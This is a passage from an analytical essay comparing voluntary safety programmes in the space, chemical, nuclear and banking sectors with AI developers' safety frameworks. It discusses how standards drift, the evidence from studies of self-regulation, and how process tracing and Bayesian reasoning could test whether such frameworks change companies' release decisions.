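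Clarke also draws his cases from disasters, so we can learn little from them about how often plans fail. He grants that realistic planning has reduced the harm from several disasters. Organisations can also write fantasy documents after a disaster. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that "lessons learned" reports often exist to prove that somebody in authority did something, regardless of what caused the disaster.

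### How NASA learned to accept damaged seals

The engineers who worked on the space shuttle constantly tested their equipment and argued about the results, yet they came to accept a fatal flaw. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist at Columbia University, spent years in the archives finding out how. She called the process "the normalization of deviance", a term people now use for failures in many kinds of organisation.

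The shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The rings were not supposed to be damaged at all, but gas damaged one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, calls the engineers' response to this first incident the critical decision. They analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and made what they thought was a repair. The next flight had no damage, so they seemed to be right. Their tests also indicated that a second ring would hold if the first one failed.

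In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes a cycle that kept repeating. Engineers found a sign of danger and officially acknowledged it. They reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and NASA launched again. Each time, they compared the new damage with the damage they had accepted before, instead of with the original design. If every review allows 10% more damage than the one before, ten reviews will raise the limit to about two and a half times its original level, even though each review approves only a small increase.

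The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the engineers' growing experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold whatever the last flight had added. NASA first put the joint in its most serious category of danger, then moved it to a lower one on the grounds that it had a backup. In the month before Challenger's last flight, NASA removed the joint from its problem-reporting system.

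The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Board objected that someone playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may be fatal. NASA's staff mostly didn't think the next launch might be fatal. The shuttle was experimental, every flight turned up dozens of oddities, and bad results alternated with good ones. In January 1985, after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, hot gas got past one ring and reached the second, and engineers realised they needed data on how the rings behaved in the cold. They didn't hurry to get it, because cold like that was rare in Florida and the second ring had survived.

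The forecast for the night before Challenger's launch was colder than for any previous flight. That evening, 34 people in three places joined a conference call. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (about 12°C). They had prepared their charts in a rush, and some of the data contradicted the limit they proposed. NASA's managers attacked the analysis. Thiokol's team left the call to confer, and four of its managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke. The engineers didn't know that people elsewhere on the call had been preparing to cancel the launch. Challenger broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board.

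Vaughan found that people at NASA mostly followed the rules, which is more disturbing than the popular explanation that managers broke them to meet a schedule. NASA expected engineers to support every recommendation with numbers, and the engineers lacked the numbers because earlier reviews had made the problem seem minor. The schedule mattered too, largely because it determined which problems were considered serious enough to spend time on.

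In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. The Board found nearly the same history. Foam had come off on many flights without disaster, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. After a large piece fell off in October 2002, managers set a deadline for fixing the problem, then postponed it until after the flight on which Columbia was lost. This history supports Vaughan's theory to some extent. However, the Board's agreement with her is not independent evidence, because she largely wrote its chapter on the subject, according to the editors of a NASA history volume that includes her *Changing NASA* (2006).

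A harder problem for the theory is that, before an accident, the normalization of deviance can look identical to sensible learning. An engineer who finds that a part tolerates more wear than expected should sometimes relax the limit, and NASA presumably accepted many oddities that never hurt anyone. It also stopped flying to repair problems that it recognised as dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct. The Board observes that the engineers understood what was happening to the seals and the foam, but never why, which helps tell the two apart. A long run of lucky results is weak grounds for relaxing a limit if nobody can explain them.

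Vaughan later studied American air traffic control because it had done better under similar pressures, including a shortage of money and a schedule to keep. In 2004 controllers from Boston and Manchester, New Hampshire, moved into a shared radar centre, where they struggled to hear one another and resented differences in pay and skill. Managers, union representatives and controllers argued until they agreed to redesign the room and divide the airspace differently. Controllers had a union and, since the 1990s, a legal right to help shape new technology, so they could object without relying on their bosses' goodwill. That may be why they succeeded where Thiokol's engineers failed. But unlike those engineers, controllers handle standard aircraft and usually discover a mistake within minutes. With only two organisations to compare, nobody can say how much each difference mattered.

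### A hypothesis about AI companies

None of these researchers studied AI companies, so what follows is a hypothesis. An AI developer may at first treat severe risk as a possible reason not to build or release something. Under competitive pressure, it may gradually redefine the risk as a set of tasks that staff can finish before the planned launch. This could happen without anyone deciding to abandon safety, and even if most people at the company still care about it.

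Wright and Nyberg's seven operations suggest what to look for, although each has a harmless explanation as well.

| Operation | What it could look like at an AI developer | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Executives present safety mainly as a way to win customers' trust | Safer products often are better products |
| Disassociation | Staff discuss safeguards freely, but nobody can suggest not building the model | The company has already considered that and can defend its answer |
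| Incorporation | Every model goes through the same tests in the weeks before launch | Repeating tests lets staff compare models |
| Commensuration | Managers treat a good score as proof of low risk | They have to measure something |
| Proselytization | The company urges rivals and governments to copy its framework | The framework is worth copying |
| Purification | After a bad quarter, the company drops the promises that could delay a launch | Those promises never reduced the risk |
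| Dilution | The team for severe risks joins a department that also handles spam and privacy | The larger department has more influence over launches |

Several AI developers have loosened parts of their frameworks, but this alone doesn't confirm the hypothesis. Climate scientists gave the Australian companies no reason to relax between 2005 and 2015, but an AI company might learn that a danger was smaller than it had feared, or that a safeguard was useless, and then it ought to change its policy. If the hypothesis is right, companies will relax their promises when keeping them becomes expensive, whether or not they have learned anything reassuring.

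The most important difference between the Australian companies and some AI developers is that those developers were founded out of concern about the risk. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to ensure that advanced AI would benefit everyone. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose. A bank can drop its climate programme without changing its main business, but a company that recruited its staff by promising to take catastrophe seriously could lose many of them if it stopped doing so. Those staff may also have more authority than a bank's sustainability manager had.

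Founding a company to address a risk could plausibly protect it from the retreat that Wright and Nyberg describe, in which people who care mainly about profit overrule people who care about the problem. It offers much less protection from what happened at NASA. Vaughan writes that the people there felt a personal moral obligation to keep their crews safe. That didn't help, because the level of damage they accepted had risen and they sincerely believed it was safe. A strong sense of mission might even make this worse, since people who are sure of their good intentions may feel less need to have their reasoning checked.

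AI developers also resemble NASA in working with an experimental technology that keeps surprising them. They release one model after another, and it is natural to compare the danger of each with that of the last. Even if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, the total increase can be large. OpenAI's biological weapons threshold partly guards against this by using a fixed 2021 baseline. The company's exception for dangerous releases by competitors has the opposite effect, because it depends on what competitors release, which changes over time.

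Clarke's work also suggests that safeguards a company has promised but never had to use may not work. A developer could have a plan for the theft of its most dangerous model that works only if the theft happens on a weekday and security staff notice it immediately. Alyeska could not spill 200,000 barrels of oil for practice, but an AI company can rehearse many of its emergencies cheaply, for example by hiring people to attack its filters every week.

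These differences make it possible to test the hypothesis in parts. To test the part about commercial pressure, someone could check whether a company keeps its most expensive promises after falling behind its rivals. If it kept them through a bad year, and the promises were the reason for its decisions, the hypothesis would be wrong about that company. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra might turn out to be such a case. If companies founded to address the risk dropped their expensive promises as quickly as the rest, founding purpose would seem to matter little.

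Testing for drifting standards would take more cooperation. A company could give outside experts the test results for its newest model and the thresholds it published several years earlier, then ask what those thresholds required, without revealing its own decision. If the experts reached the same decision, the company's standard probably hasn't drifted. If they would have stopped the release, the company should be able to point to something it has learned since then, beyond the fact that earlier models caused no disaster.

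The test of an emergency plan is an unannounced drill in which a key person is on holiday and the first alarm is misleading. If staff can still shut down access to a dangerous model in the time they promised, Clarke's criticism doesn't apply to that plan.

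## What earlier voluntary programmes in other industries changed

Case studies of banks, oil companies and space shuttles can show how a commitment fades, but they rarely show what would have happened without it. Research on industrial pollution offers better evidence of this, because since 1987 American factories have had to report their emissions of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not they have promised to reduce them. Researchers can therefore compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with companies that stayed out. The results are mostly disappointing, although one programme seems to have prevented many accidents without reducing pollution.

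### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created a programme called Responsible Care and made joining it a condition of membership.

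Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than a hundred management practices. The codes listed practices to adopt but did not specify how much pollution a company should cut. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but could have complied by using less paper in its offices, as King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

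King and Lenox tested whether the programme could work without penalties. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because the EPA's list includes both food colouring and phosgene, a chemical weapon. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

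The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest (King and Lenox asked business students which names they recognised), but also dirtier than similar companies. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they are cautious about claiming that the programme made its members worse, but more confident that it didn't make them improve faster.

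The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members cut theirs no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began cutting theirs faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' and regulators' attention to companies outside it. If so, the programme did some good, but mostly by changing companies that never signed up, and a comparison between members and non-members would not show this benefit.

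### Companies that join are different to begin with

The main statistical problem in this research is self-selection. Companies choose whether to join, and their reasons for joining may also affect how much they pollute.

Suppose a company has already ordered cleaner equipment and joins a voluntary programme because it can keep the promise at no extra cost. Its emissions fall by 30%, while those of a company that stayed out fall by 10%. The programme made no difference, although comparing the two companies suggests that it made a large one. Now suppose the company that joins has old plants and a terrible reputation. It would have cut its emissions by 2% on its own, but cuts them by 6% because of the programme. The programme tripled the company's reduction, which is still smaller than that of the company that stayed out.

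*Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* describes a debate after the 1970s among analysts of energy conservation programmes, over whether these programmes attract companies that have already improved or companies with more left to improve. Harrison, who wrote the paper, thinks the first is more likely when a programme offers no subsidy, because companies that have already paid for an improvement can join and take credit for it. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, seem closer to the second group, since they started out dirtier than non-members.

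One way around the problem is to find something that makes a company more likely to join but has no direct effect on the plant under study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger illustrate this with Dow Chemical in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their research. If local politicians in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, the company as a whole may find it easier to join Responsible Care. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, even though nothing about Louisiana has changed. Researchers can use such cases to estimate how membership affects a plant. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another, so the estimate would be wrong if Dow's engineers in New Jersey taught their colleagues in Louisiana what they had learned.

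In the published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline. The early version of the study, which covered fewer plants, also found no reduction, but most of its tests showed no clear increase. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut its members' pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raised their pollution.

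The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per hundred plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per hundred plants, though even that reduction would save $180 million a year.

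A plausible reason that one programme would prevent accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and stops production, whereas a plant can release legal amounts of pollution for years at little cost to its owner. King and Lenox had noted that an industry programme can spread good practice without penalties when the practice also benefits the companies that adopt it. Managers who already want to avoid explosions will listen to a competitor who knows how, but they have less reason to listen to advice on expensive ways to protect people outside the company.

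### What happened when Responsible Care added auditors

Critics often faulted Responsible Care for its lack of outside checks. In 2002 the American Chemistry Council announced that every member would need certification from an independent auditor. The new system started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Much of the programme was no longer voluntary by 2002, because laws and regulations had come to cover the same activities. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, report that this overlap grew from 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 to 75% in 2002.

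The change made a good natural experiment. If the auditors made a difference, members' performance should have improved more after 2005 than that of other chemical plants, which had no new audits. The same three researchers made this comparison for 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 in a 2019 study with a similar title, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked for an effect on accidents at 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies, and found none.

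This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that audits will make voluntary commitments work, but it depends on what the auditors examined. They checked that a company had a management system and could show progress with it. The programme still set no limit on emissions, so a plant with excellent records could pass while heavily polluting the air. Michael Power's complaint about auditors who check a system of controls instead of the work applies well here. The accident result may also have arisen because membership had already prevented most of the accidents that better management could prevent, leaving the auditors little to improve.

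### A government target that companies met early

The EPA ran a voluntary programme from 1991 to 1995 called 33/50, after its goal of cutting releases of 17 dangerous chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The EPA wrote to chief executives asking them to take part, and roughly 1,300 companies agreed. Participants could choose how much to cut, and they received certificates and favourable publicity. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* notes that they were free to go back on their pledges.

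According to the EPA, the programme reached its final goal in 1994, a year early. But the EPA measured progress from 1988, three years before it first wrote to companies asking for commitments, so they could count cuts they had already made. An AI developer could do the same by promising to double its safety spending compared with a year when it spent very little.

*Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) tested the programme with data on 2,034 plants. All 197 companies that owned the plants had joined, but only some of the plants had made their own commitments. The plants with commitments did not cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by more than the others. Vidovic and Khanna conclude that the reductions happened for reasons unrelated to the programme.

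Their design can't quite support that conclusion. A chief executive who had signed up might have told every plant in the company to cut its releases, including those that made no separate commitment. The comparison would then show no difference between the two groups, even though the programme had influenced both. Vidovic and Khanna report that Bi and Khanna (2009) also included plants whose parent companies had never joined, and found that plants in the programme cut their releases more. Studies that compare whole companies also disagree. Researchers still haven't settled whether the programme worked, even though it had a precise goal and they had complete emissions data.

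### Certified plants that differ in what they do

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, launched in 1996. To be certified, a plant reviews its environmental practices, draws up a plan, makes particular people responsible and sets out how it will correct problems. Companies may declare their own compliance, but the organisation behind the standard encourages them to hire an outside auditor, who then returns every year. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant. Like Responsible Care, the standard requires a management system but not a particular level of emissions.

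Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that certification under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, reduced the time American plants spent breaking clean air rules by about 25 days a year. Their sample had 3,709 plants, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001. They counted the months in 2000 and 2001 in which each plant was breaking the rules, and controlled for its record in 1995 and 1996, before the standard existed or had spread. They also modelled which plants would seek certification and adjusted their estimate for this self-selection.

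Most of that figure comes from the adjustment. Potoski and Prakash report averages of 11.4% of the time for certified plants and 12.5% for the others, a difference of about four days a year. The adjustment may well be right, since plants with middling records were the most likely to seek certification, and they had more to fix than plants with perfect ones. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the model of who joins. Potoski and Prakash acknowledge that their study has the weaknesses of any non-experimental research, and that other voluntary programmes may account for some of the effect. They also don't claim that the standard would work if the law behind it were weaker.

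In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), the same researchers studied pollution instead of legal compliance. In a sample of over 3,000 plants, certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones.

*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) examined what plants did after they were certified. On average, certified plants performed no better than uncertified ones. Those that implemented the standard thoroughly did perform better, but those that implemented it poorly did not. Both groups held the same certificate, so a customer or regulator who relied on it couldn't tell them apart. These results are quantitative evidence of the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

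Thorough implementation may not have caused the better performance. A plant with capable managers might follow the standard carefully and also pollute less, but it might have polluted less without the standard. Self-selection is still a problem here because plants choose how seriously to take the programme, as well as whether to join.

Differences between the plants in the two programmes could help explain why audits were associated with improvement under ISO 14001 but not under Responsible Care, which modelled its certification on the same standard. Only 4% of the plants in Potoski and Prakash's first study had chosen to pay for ISO 14001, and many of them presumably meant to use it. Every member of the American Chemistry Council had to accept certification or leave. Companies probably learn more from an audit when they want to find their own mistakes than when they need certification to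 keep their membership.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

Supporters of self-regulation usually point to the American nuclear industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They believed another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other companies' plants. They watch people work as well as reading records, and they know from their own jobs what a badly run control room looks like. INPO then gives the plant a grade, which it doesn't publish but has shared at meetings of the industry's chief executives. There, the head of the worst plant has to face other executives whose companies could suffer from its mistakes.

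Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Their own insurance company considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires all reactor operators to contribute to compensation if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance will cover. Even a company that runs its reactors perfectly may therefore have to pay for another company's accident, so it has a good reason to care how others run theirs.

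All this is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut down a reactor. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the commission its private assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. INPO can be discreet with a company that cooperates because it can turn to the commission if the company refuses.

The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in 1994 that INPO had been highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox accept this and contrast INPO with Responsible Care. They point out that INPO had fewer companies to manage, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the government could punish those that cheated.

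The evidence that INPO succeeded is nevertheless weaker in one respect than the evidence that Responsible Care failed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in industries with few companies, nearly all of them tend to adopt a programme at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. This happened with INPO. The regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so reactors might have become safer without INPO. INPO's mechanism makes sense and people who studied it closely were impressed, but nobody can say how many accidents it prevented.

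### Banks that promised net zero

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance shows how quickly a voluntary programme can collapse when membership becomes unpopular. It began in 2021 with United Nations support. Member banks promised to cut the emissions they finance through loans and investments to net zero by 2050, and to set interim targets.

Between December 2024 and January 2025, the six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Republican politicians had accused climate alliances of breaking competition law, and Donald Trump was about to return to the White House. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the requirement to align their business with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer, and in October the members voted to end the alliance as a membership organisation.

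A bank that leaves an alliance doesn't necessarily change its lending. Several of the American banks said they would keep their own climate targets, though Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 target for financed emissions in February 2025. If the promises hadn't led members to lend less to coal and oil companies than they otherwise would have, the end of the alliance did little harm.

Competition law could also affect safety agreements between AI companies. King and Lenox explain that it often limits the penalties a trade association can impose on its members, which is one reason Responsible Care was so lenient. A court could see an agreement between AI developers to delay dangerous models as an agreement between rivals to restrict supply. Governments can remove that obstacle by making the rule themselves or by legally protecting companies that cooperate on safety.

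### Which features went with real change, and whether AI developers have them

Andrew King argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes share three features: someone outside the industry can put pressure on members, impartial people check whether members comply, and there is a forum for revising the rules. AI developers have the third, since all twelve frameworks that METR compared include a procedure for updates. Outside pressure and impartial checks are less well established. Earlier programmes also suggest a few more conditions for effectiveness.

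| Feature | Record in other industries | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can punish a company that breaks its promise | Present for INPO, absent for 33/50 and early Responsible Care | Partly: California, New York and the European Union have begun to put some of the promises into law |
| Inspectors examine the work, not only the management system | INPO's teams do; Responsible Care's auditors checked the system, with no measurable effect | Varies by company; at OpenAI, the company's own leaders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold |
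| Outsiders can measure the result | Factories must report toxic emissions by law | Only in part, since companies choose many of the tests they report |
| Companies pay for one another's failures | Reactor operators share the cost of a major accident | They share a reputation, but no scheme makes one developer pay for another's accident |
| The company itself suffers from the harm | Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution | True of stolen model weights, less so of harm to strangers |
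| Companies compete only weakly | True of electricity companies when they set up INPO | The opposite |

None of these features has strong evidence behind it on its own. INPO had most of them at once, so its record can't show which ones mattered, and researchers have never tested them by adding one at a time. The closest they have come is studying the certification of Responsible Care, and they found no effect.

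The results on accidents suggest which AI commitments are most likely to work without much outside pressure. A developer would lose a great deal if a competitor or a foreign government stole its best model, so it has its own reasons for good security, and an industry body could help just by sharing what works. A filter that stops people from making biological weapons mostly protects people who aren't customers, and it may annoy customers who are legitimate biologists. Developers have some selfish reasons to build such filters, but they gain less than the public does from improving them.

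AI developers that release a long system card with each model tell the public far more than many earlier voluntary programmes required. Harrison cites a study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements in Europe, of which 118 didn't require companies to report monitoring results and 47 didn't require any monitoring. But King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because the law required members and non-members to report the same chemicals in the same way. They warned that such research would be almost impossible in many other industries. If two AI developers use different tests for biological risk, and a third publishes nothing, nobody can compare them in this way.

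The leading AI developers could copy INPO's inspections without waiting for a government. There are few of them, and their engineers would recognise one another's shortcuts. They would have to protect trade secrets, perhaps by using inspectors who have recently left the industry. Competition would be a harder problem, because an AI developer that holds back a model for two months might lose customers to competitors. Nuclear operators rarely faced that risk when they shut a reactor for repairs.

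## What evidence can tell changed decisions from changed documents

Only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks, and they have no common measure of results comparable to the chemical industry's emissions reports. Anyone who wants to know whether a framework changed a company's decisions therefore has to examine particular decisions closely, and should work out beforehand what evidence would show that it did or did not.

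### What to look for at each level

The table sets out what an observer with good access should find at each of the four levels of effect.

| Level | Where to look | If the framework matters | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | The text, as a model approaches a threshold | The threshold stays where it was, or the company publishes new evidence for moving it | The company loosens the threshold shortly before a model would cross it |
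| Working practice | Staff and computing power | Testers get people and computing time that product teams wanted, even in busy months | Testers give up their computing time whenever a launch is close |
| Strategic decisions | Release dates | A launch waits when a safeguard fails, for about as long as the repair takes | The launch goes ahead, and staff rewrite the report |
| Strategic decisions | Products | The company drops a feature or turns away customers, and loses sales | It restricts only products that few people wanted |
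| Strategic decisions | Advice from safety staff | Leaders follow it in some cases where that is expensive | Leaders overrule it whenever an important launch is at stake |
| The risk itself | Attacks on the released model | Skilled attackers get less dangerous help than they would without the safeguard | They get as much as before |

If leaders never overrule their safety staff, the staff may be powerful, or they may have learned to recommend only what the leaders will accept. An occasional overruling at least shows that someone gave unwelcome advice.

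Interpreting a change to a framework's text requires knowing when the change was made relative to the company's other decisions. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. It released its Grok 4 model in July, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI may have removed the thresholds because Grok 4 exceeded them, or it might have concluded that it had chosen them poorly. It published no account of the revision that would let outsiders check.

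Companies loosen their frameworks more often than they tighten them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that 75% of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Language models helped classify the changes, and no other person classified them independently. The count also doesn't show what each company was about to launch when it made a change, and without that information, readers can't tell whether the company was correcting a commitment or avoiding it.

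Loosening a threshold just before a model crosses it is some evidence that the framework influenced the company. A company that ignored its framework wouldn't bother to edit it. Somebody must have expected that openly breaking the promise would cause trouble with staff, journalists or a regulator. But if the launch then went ahead as planned, the framework changed the paperwork without changing the strategic decision.

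### Promises that nothing has tested

An if-then commitment requires a safeguard only once a model reaches a threshold. Until then, a company that would honour the commitment and one that would abandon it can behave identically, so a perfect record shouldn't change anyone's opinion of either. Preparation is more informative, because a developer that expects to keep its promise will probably start building the safeguard before it needs it.

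A safeguard that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of a changed decision for a different reason, which political scientists have studied in treaties. Countries generally comply with their treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argued that compliance is easy because governments choose which treaties to sign, and most treaties require only a little more than governments would have done anyway. They were responding to several scholars who by the 1990s had concluded from this compliance that enforcement isn't very important.

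They illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends thirty concerts and counts the wrong notes. The orchestras in her district rehearse 75% less than they used to, yet they make no more mistakes than orchestras in a neighbouring district that kept its budget. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras have probably switched to easier pieces.

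Downs and his co-authors therefore want to know an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires a country to depart from what it would have done without the agreement. Nobody can observe what the country would have done, so they suggest using as a rough baseline either what it was doing when it signed or what it would have done if earlier trends had continued. The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a developer tested its models for two weeks in 2022, three in 2023 and four in 2024, then adopted a framework and tested for five weeks in 2025. The framework added a week compared with 2024, but nothing compared with the trend, which already predicted five weeks.

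A company's record of keeping shallow promises is also a poor guide to whether it will keep deep ones. In Downs and colleagues' model of a trade treaty, tariffs start at 100% and each country is tempted to cheat. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Although AI frameworks aren't treaties, the temptation to break a promise presumably grows in a similar way as the promise becomes more demanding.

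Time is one of the most expensive things a leading AI developer can give up. Ball argues in *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do* that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. Each week of delay uses up part of that period. Delaying a minor model that nobody is waiting for costs far less, so it is weaker evidence that a commitment changed a decision.

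The timing of a company's spending also matters. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes costs paid at the start from costs that an organisation will have to keep paying. An expensive testing laboratory is mostly the first kind, and managers can still ignore its results after it is built. If the company also gives up two days of computing time before every launch, that is better evidence that its decisions have changed, because it could stop at any time and save the money.

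### Evidence a claim must survive, and evidence that nearly proves it

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to explain single events, such as a war or a tax reform. They check rival explanations against detailed evidence of how the event came about. The method suits the study of AI companies because nobody can repeat a launch with the safety framework removed.

Suppose a developer postpones a model by seven weeks and attributes the delay to its safety framework, saying the model failed a biological test. If that is true, whoever moved the date must have known the result. An email showing that managers moved the date on 3 March, a week before the biologists had any results, would refute the explanation. Researchers call this a hoop test, because an explanation must pass it to remain plausible. Passing is only weak evidence for the explanation, since managers who delayed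 the model for another reason may also have known the result.

In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence nearly proves the explanation, but failing to find it barely weakens it. An example would be a message of 11 March in which the head of product told a colleague that the model was ready, two large customers were waiting for it, and she was postponing the launch only because the framework ruled out launching without a filter. She would have had little reason to write this if the framework hadn't mattered. But many companies make these decisions in conversation, so the framework could have caused the delay without anyone writing such a message.

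Most evidence is weaker than either kind. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, think researchers should stop sorting evidence into named tests, because its strength is a matter of degree. They discuss an earlier illustration of a smoking gun, in which the evidence had a 20% chance of turning up if the hypothesis was true and a 5% chance if it was false. Such evidence is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true, but it is far from proof. Bennett, the political scientist who devised that illustration, has since come to admire their approach, and his *A Seminal Achievement* (2022) recommends their later book even to researchers who would rather not put numbers on their judgements.

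### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Its simplest version uses odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)*

Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 of 1,000 similar companies have a framework that alters their release decisions and 700 don't. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second delay a model in a typical year, that makes 120 companies and 140 companies. Learning that one of the 1,000 companies delayed a model last year therefore raises the chance that its framework alters release decisions from 30% to 120 out of 260, or about 46%. Although a delay is twice as likely at a company whose framework alters release decisions, this company's framework still probably doesn't alter them.

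Suppose instead that the delay was expensive and predictable from the framework. The model failed a test named in the framework, and the company held the launch until the safeguard the framework required was working, while customers left for a competitor. Perhaps 30% of the first group would have a delay like this in a given year, but only 3% of the second, because few companies would give up that much money for some other reason and happen to do it in the way the framework required. That makes 90 companies in the first group and 21 in the second, so your belief that this company is in the first group should rise to about 81%.

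| Evidence (invented figures) | Chance if the framework alters release decisions | Chance if it doesn't | Belief, starting each time from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delay | 40% | 20% | 46% |
| No delay | 60% | 80% | 24% |
| An expensive delay that the framework called for | 30% | 3% | 81% |
| An executive credits the framework with changing decisions | 90% | 60% | 39% |

A year without any delay lowers the belief only slightly, because most companies in both groups would have such a year. People who start with different beliefs will end with different ones. After the expensive delay, a sceptic who started at 10% should move to about 53%, and an optimist who started at 60% should move to about 94%. Fairfield and Charman suggest that researchers who can't agree on a starting point could report only how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than the other, and let readers apply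 that to their own starting beliefs.

They also propose measuring the strength of evidence in decibels. Each tenfold increase in the likelihood ratio adds ten decibels, so the ordinary delay provides about 3 and the expensive one 10. They would call evidence decisive at around 30 decibels, when it is a thousand times more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. By that standard, even an expensive delay that the framework called for is well short of decisive, though three independent pieces of evidence that strong would be enough.

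Sources that credit a safety framework with changing a decision are often not independent of one another. If an executive credits the framework in a speech, the company repeats the claim on its website, and a newspaper reports it, the website and the newspaper add almost nothing to the speech. Fairfield and Charman explain that a researcher who has already taken one piece of evidence into account must ask how surprising the next one still is, given the first.

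They give similar advice about testimony. An interview shows only that somebody made a statement, so the researcher has to ask how likely that person was to make it if it were false. For example, Anthropic writes in a 2026 version of its policy that it considers the policy to have succeeded as a forcing function in the past. It would probably write that if it were true, but it might also write it if the effect had been small.

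Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that he intended such policies as a forcing function when he developed the idea with METR in 2023. His account is good evidence of their purpose, but not of whether they worked, since he would be equally likely to describe that purpose either way.

### Other reasons a company might delay a model

Calculations like these go wrong when people compare the framework with a vague "something else". Fairfield and Charman give the example of a murder where the police find one suspect's glove at the scene. The glove is strong evidence against its owner if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is the owner's bitter ex-spouse, who could have taken the glove and planted it. A model's delay has at least five common explanations besides the framework, and each predicts something different.

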